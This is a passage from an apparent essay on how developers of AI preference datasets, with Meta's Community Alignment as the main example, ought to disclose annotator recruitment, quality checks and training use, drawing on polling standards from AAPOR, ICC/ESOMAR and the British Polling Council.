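| Checks and exclusions | Each check, and how many people it removed from each group | Detailed checks; only a total for removals |
| Combining choices | How the developer handled disagreement | Individual choices released |
| Use in training | Which models learned from the data, and how | No deployed model named |

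Zhang and colleagues disclose far more than most developers do. They print the instructions for annotators, who were told to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. Readers need these instructions to interpret the choices, because the same choice would mean something else if the annotator had been following a company rulebook. They also print the Llama model's instructions for writing prompts and responses, so readers can see which subjects it had to avoid.

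#### What the published tables reveal

Detailed tables let readers see information that a summary leaves out. The researchers describe their US subset as balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but 16% of its 350 annotators (about 56 people) preferred not to state their ethnicity. If most of them belonged to the same group, the true ethnic mix could be quite different from the recorded one. "Balanced" is still defensible, but a reader who saw only that word would not know about the missing answers.

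The tables also colour the shares that fall within 5% or 10% of the targets, but they don't print the targets. For ethnicity, the researchers say they used census figures or the best alternative. They don't give a source for the age, gender and education of AI users, which are harder to establish. If a target for older users came from a poor survey, a sample could match it closely and still have the wrong age mix.

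#### Who was invited and who was removed

Zhang and colleagues don't give the numbers behind their finding that some groups were less likely than others to finish. Suppose a vendor invites 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and 600 of the younger group finish but only 200 of the older. The developer could take 200 from each group to balance the sample by age. Readers should still be more cautious about the older group, because four in five of the older people invited didn't finish, and those who did may be unusually comfortable with technology.

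The account of quality checks is unusually thorough. Every annotator first completed ten training tasks. In this phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. Annotators who failed two or more were removed, and groups of 500 annotators could move on only after passing at least 85% of their tests. During the main phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors looked for poor explanations, copied text and signs of AI use.

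The researchers removed more than 350 people for repeatedly failing checks, but they don't break this number down by reason, country or education, or say whether those people's earlier choices stayed in the data. The breakdown matters because checks can remove some groups more than others. Only about 55 of the 672 US annotators had no more than secondary schooling. If the checks had removed another 50 people like them, they would have nearly halved the group.

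ABC News discloses its exclusions more clearly. For one survey in April 2025, Langer reports 3,654 invitations and 2,529 completed interviews. The pollsters then removed 63 people who had skipped at least half of the questions or were among the fastest 1%, and two who said they were under 18. A developer could publish the same kinds of counts for each age group or level of education in a short table.

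#### From responses to a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the default answer at the start of each conversation always appeared in the same position on the screen, though doing so would take only one sentence. If it always came last, careless annotators who tended to choose the first response would have made it look less popular than it was.

If a dataset includes each annotator's choices, users can weight people differently or examine disagreements. In a dataset that records only the winning response, a 51/49 split and a unanimous vote look the same. Developers who release only combined results should therefore explain how they combined them and publish the original vote split.

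A company that cites a representative dataset as evidence that its product reflects the public should disclose whether it trained the product on that dataset, and what other data it used. A million comparisons from other sources could easily outweigh the 233,319 from Community Alignment. The instructions for Community Alignment told annotators that their input would "help shape the future of AI-generated content", but the paper names no deployed chatbot that was trained on their choices. Meta may have released the data purely for research, which would be a good reason to collect them.

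### Objections to disclosure

#### Privacy

Detailed records can reveal annotators' identities. The published percentages imply that only about two of the 703 Brazilian annotators in Community Alignment were Indigenous. The researchers invited annotators to discuss subjects such as work, religion and family, and told them not to include names or addresses. Someone could still recognise a person from their ethnicity, age and a story about their job. AI makes such identification easier, and both AAPOR and ICC/ESOMAR now require researchers to guard against it.

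This is a strong reason to limit access to individual records, or to merge very small groups before publishing them, but a weak reason to withhold the rest of the list. The instructions, quota targets, pay rates and number of people removed do not identify anyone. AAPOR expects researchers to make anonymised data available for checking, usually within a year, and to explain why if they can't. A developer could meet the aim of that rule by publishing the totals and letting outside researchers analyse the individual choices under a confidentiality agreement.

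#### Trade secrets

Companies may also worry that competitors will copy their methods. Good prompts and instructions are expensive to develop, and a full account of the training data might reveal what a company is working on. British pollsters have had a similar dispute. At the January 2025 meeting, one member argued that having to release related questions might discourage clients from commissioning research to test their messages. Another warned that clients might mislead by leaving things out.

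The British rule for private polls is a sensible compromise because it ties disclosure to publication. Under polling rules, a company that uses annotators to improve its product and makes no public claim about them can keep its methods private. Once it advertises that its annotators represent the public, it should publish what readers need to assess that claim. It may not have to publish everything, since the AAPOR task force would accept a general description of the instructions given to an AI model when researchers can't share the exact text.

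A company can hardly justify keeping the basic facts about its sample secret, because competitors would gain little from learning that the pool was opt-in, that 3,000 people took part and that the quotas covered age and sex.

#### Vendors that withhold information

A developer may not know how its vendor recruited people or checked their identities. AAPOR requires researchers to state when information is missing because the supplier did not provide it. This helps readers but does not replace the missing information. The Bible Society, for example, could not inspect YouGov's fraud checks before publishing the church survey.

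Developers have more power than readers to improve disclosure because they pay for the data. ICC and ESOMAR require researchers to let clients arrange independent checks of data quality on request, and encourage companies to include the ICC/ESOMAR code in their contracts. A developer spending $500,000 on comparisons could make payment conditional on the supplier reporting how many people it invited and how many it removed in each group.

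Another route to disclosure is AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, which is free and open to research organisations. A company that joins as a fieldwork contractor must give its client the information that AAPOR's code requires, although the client decides whether to publish it. If data vendors joined, a developer could no longer say that its vendor had withheld this information. A single survey team can join without committing the rest of its company, which might make the scheme easier for a large AI developer to accept.

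#### Openness without quality

A developer could complete every item on the list truthfully and still have a badly biased pool, because describing volunteers accurately doesn't make them more like the public. A long methods appendix may even lead readers to trust a claim more than they should.

Organisations that join AAPOR's Transparency Initiative submit two reports for review and have new ones checked every two years, but AAPOR does not judge the quality of their methods. The British Polling Council says it is neither an arbiter nor a guarantee of quality. It does not allow companies to use membership as accreditation, according to its *Making A Complaint*. In 2024 the Council agreed to remind members not to call themselves "accredited" or "approved".

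Disclosure also depends on people describing their work accurately. YouGov belongs to the Council, but it had not applied all its fraud checks properly to the church survey, so a published description of those checks would have made the survey look better protected against fraud than it was. An audit might have caught the problem, which is a good reason to give clients or outside bodies access to a vendor's records.

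Still, critics need to know how a sample was drawn and who is in it. Outsiders could question the church survey because they knew its method and could compare it with surveys that used random samples. Community Alignment's tables show that its balanced US subset has too few people without higher education. If a developer described its pool only as "representative", critics could not find such a problem, and the developer would have little reason to fix it.

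A developer should therefore publish the results of its tests as well as its procedures, including any benchmark questions on which the pool did badly. For the pool in which 55% preferred the warm response, an honest note might read:

> We recruited 3,000 US adults from an opt-in panel and matched them to the census on age and sex. People who are offline could not take part. Three-quarters of participants use chatbots, compared with about half of US adults. We did not weight for this and give no margin of error. Chatbot users preferred the warm response more often than non-users did, so our figure of 55% preferring it is probably too high for US adults.
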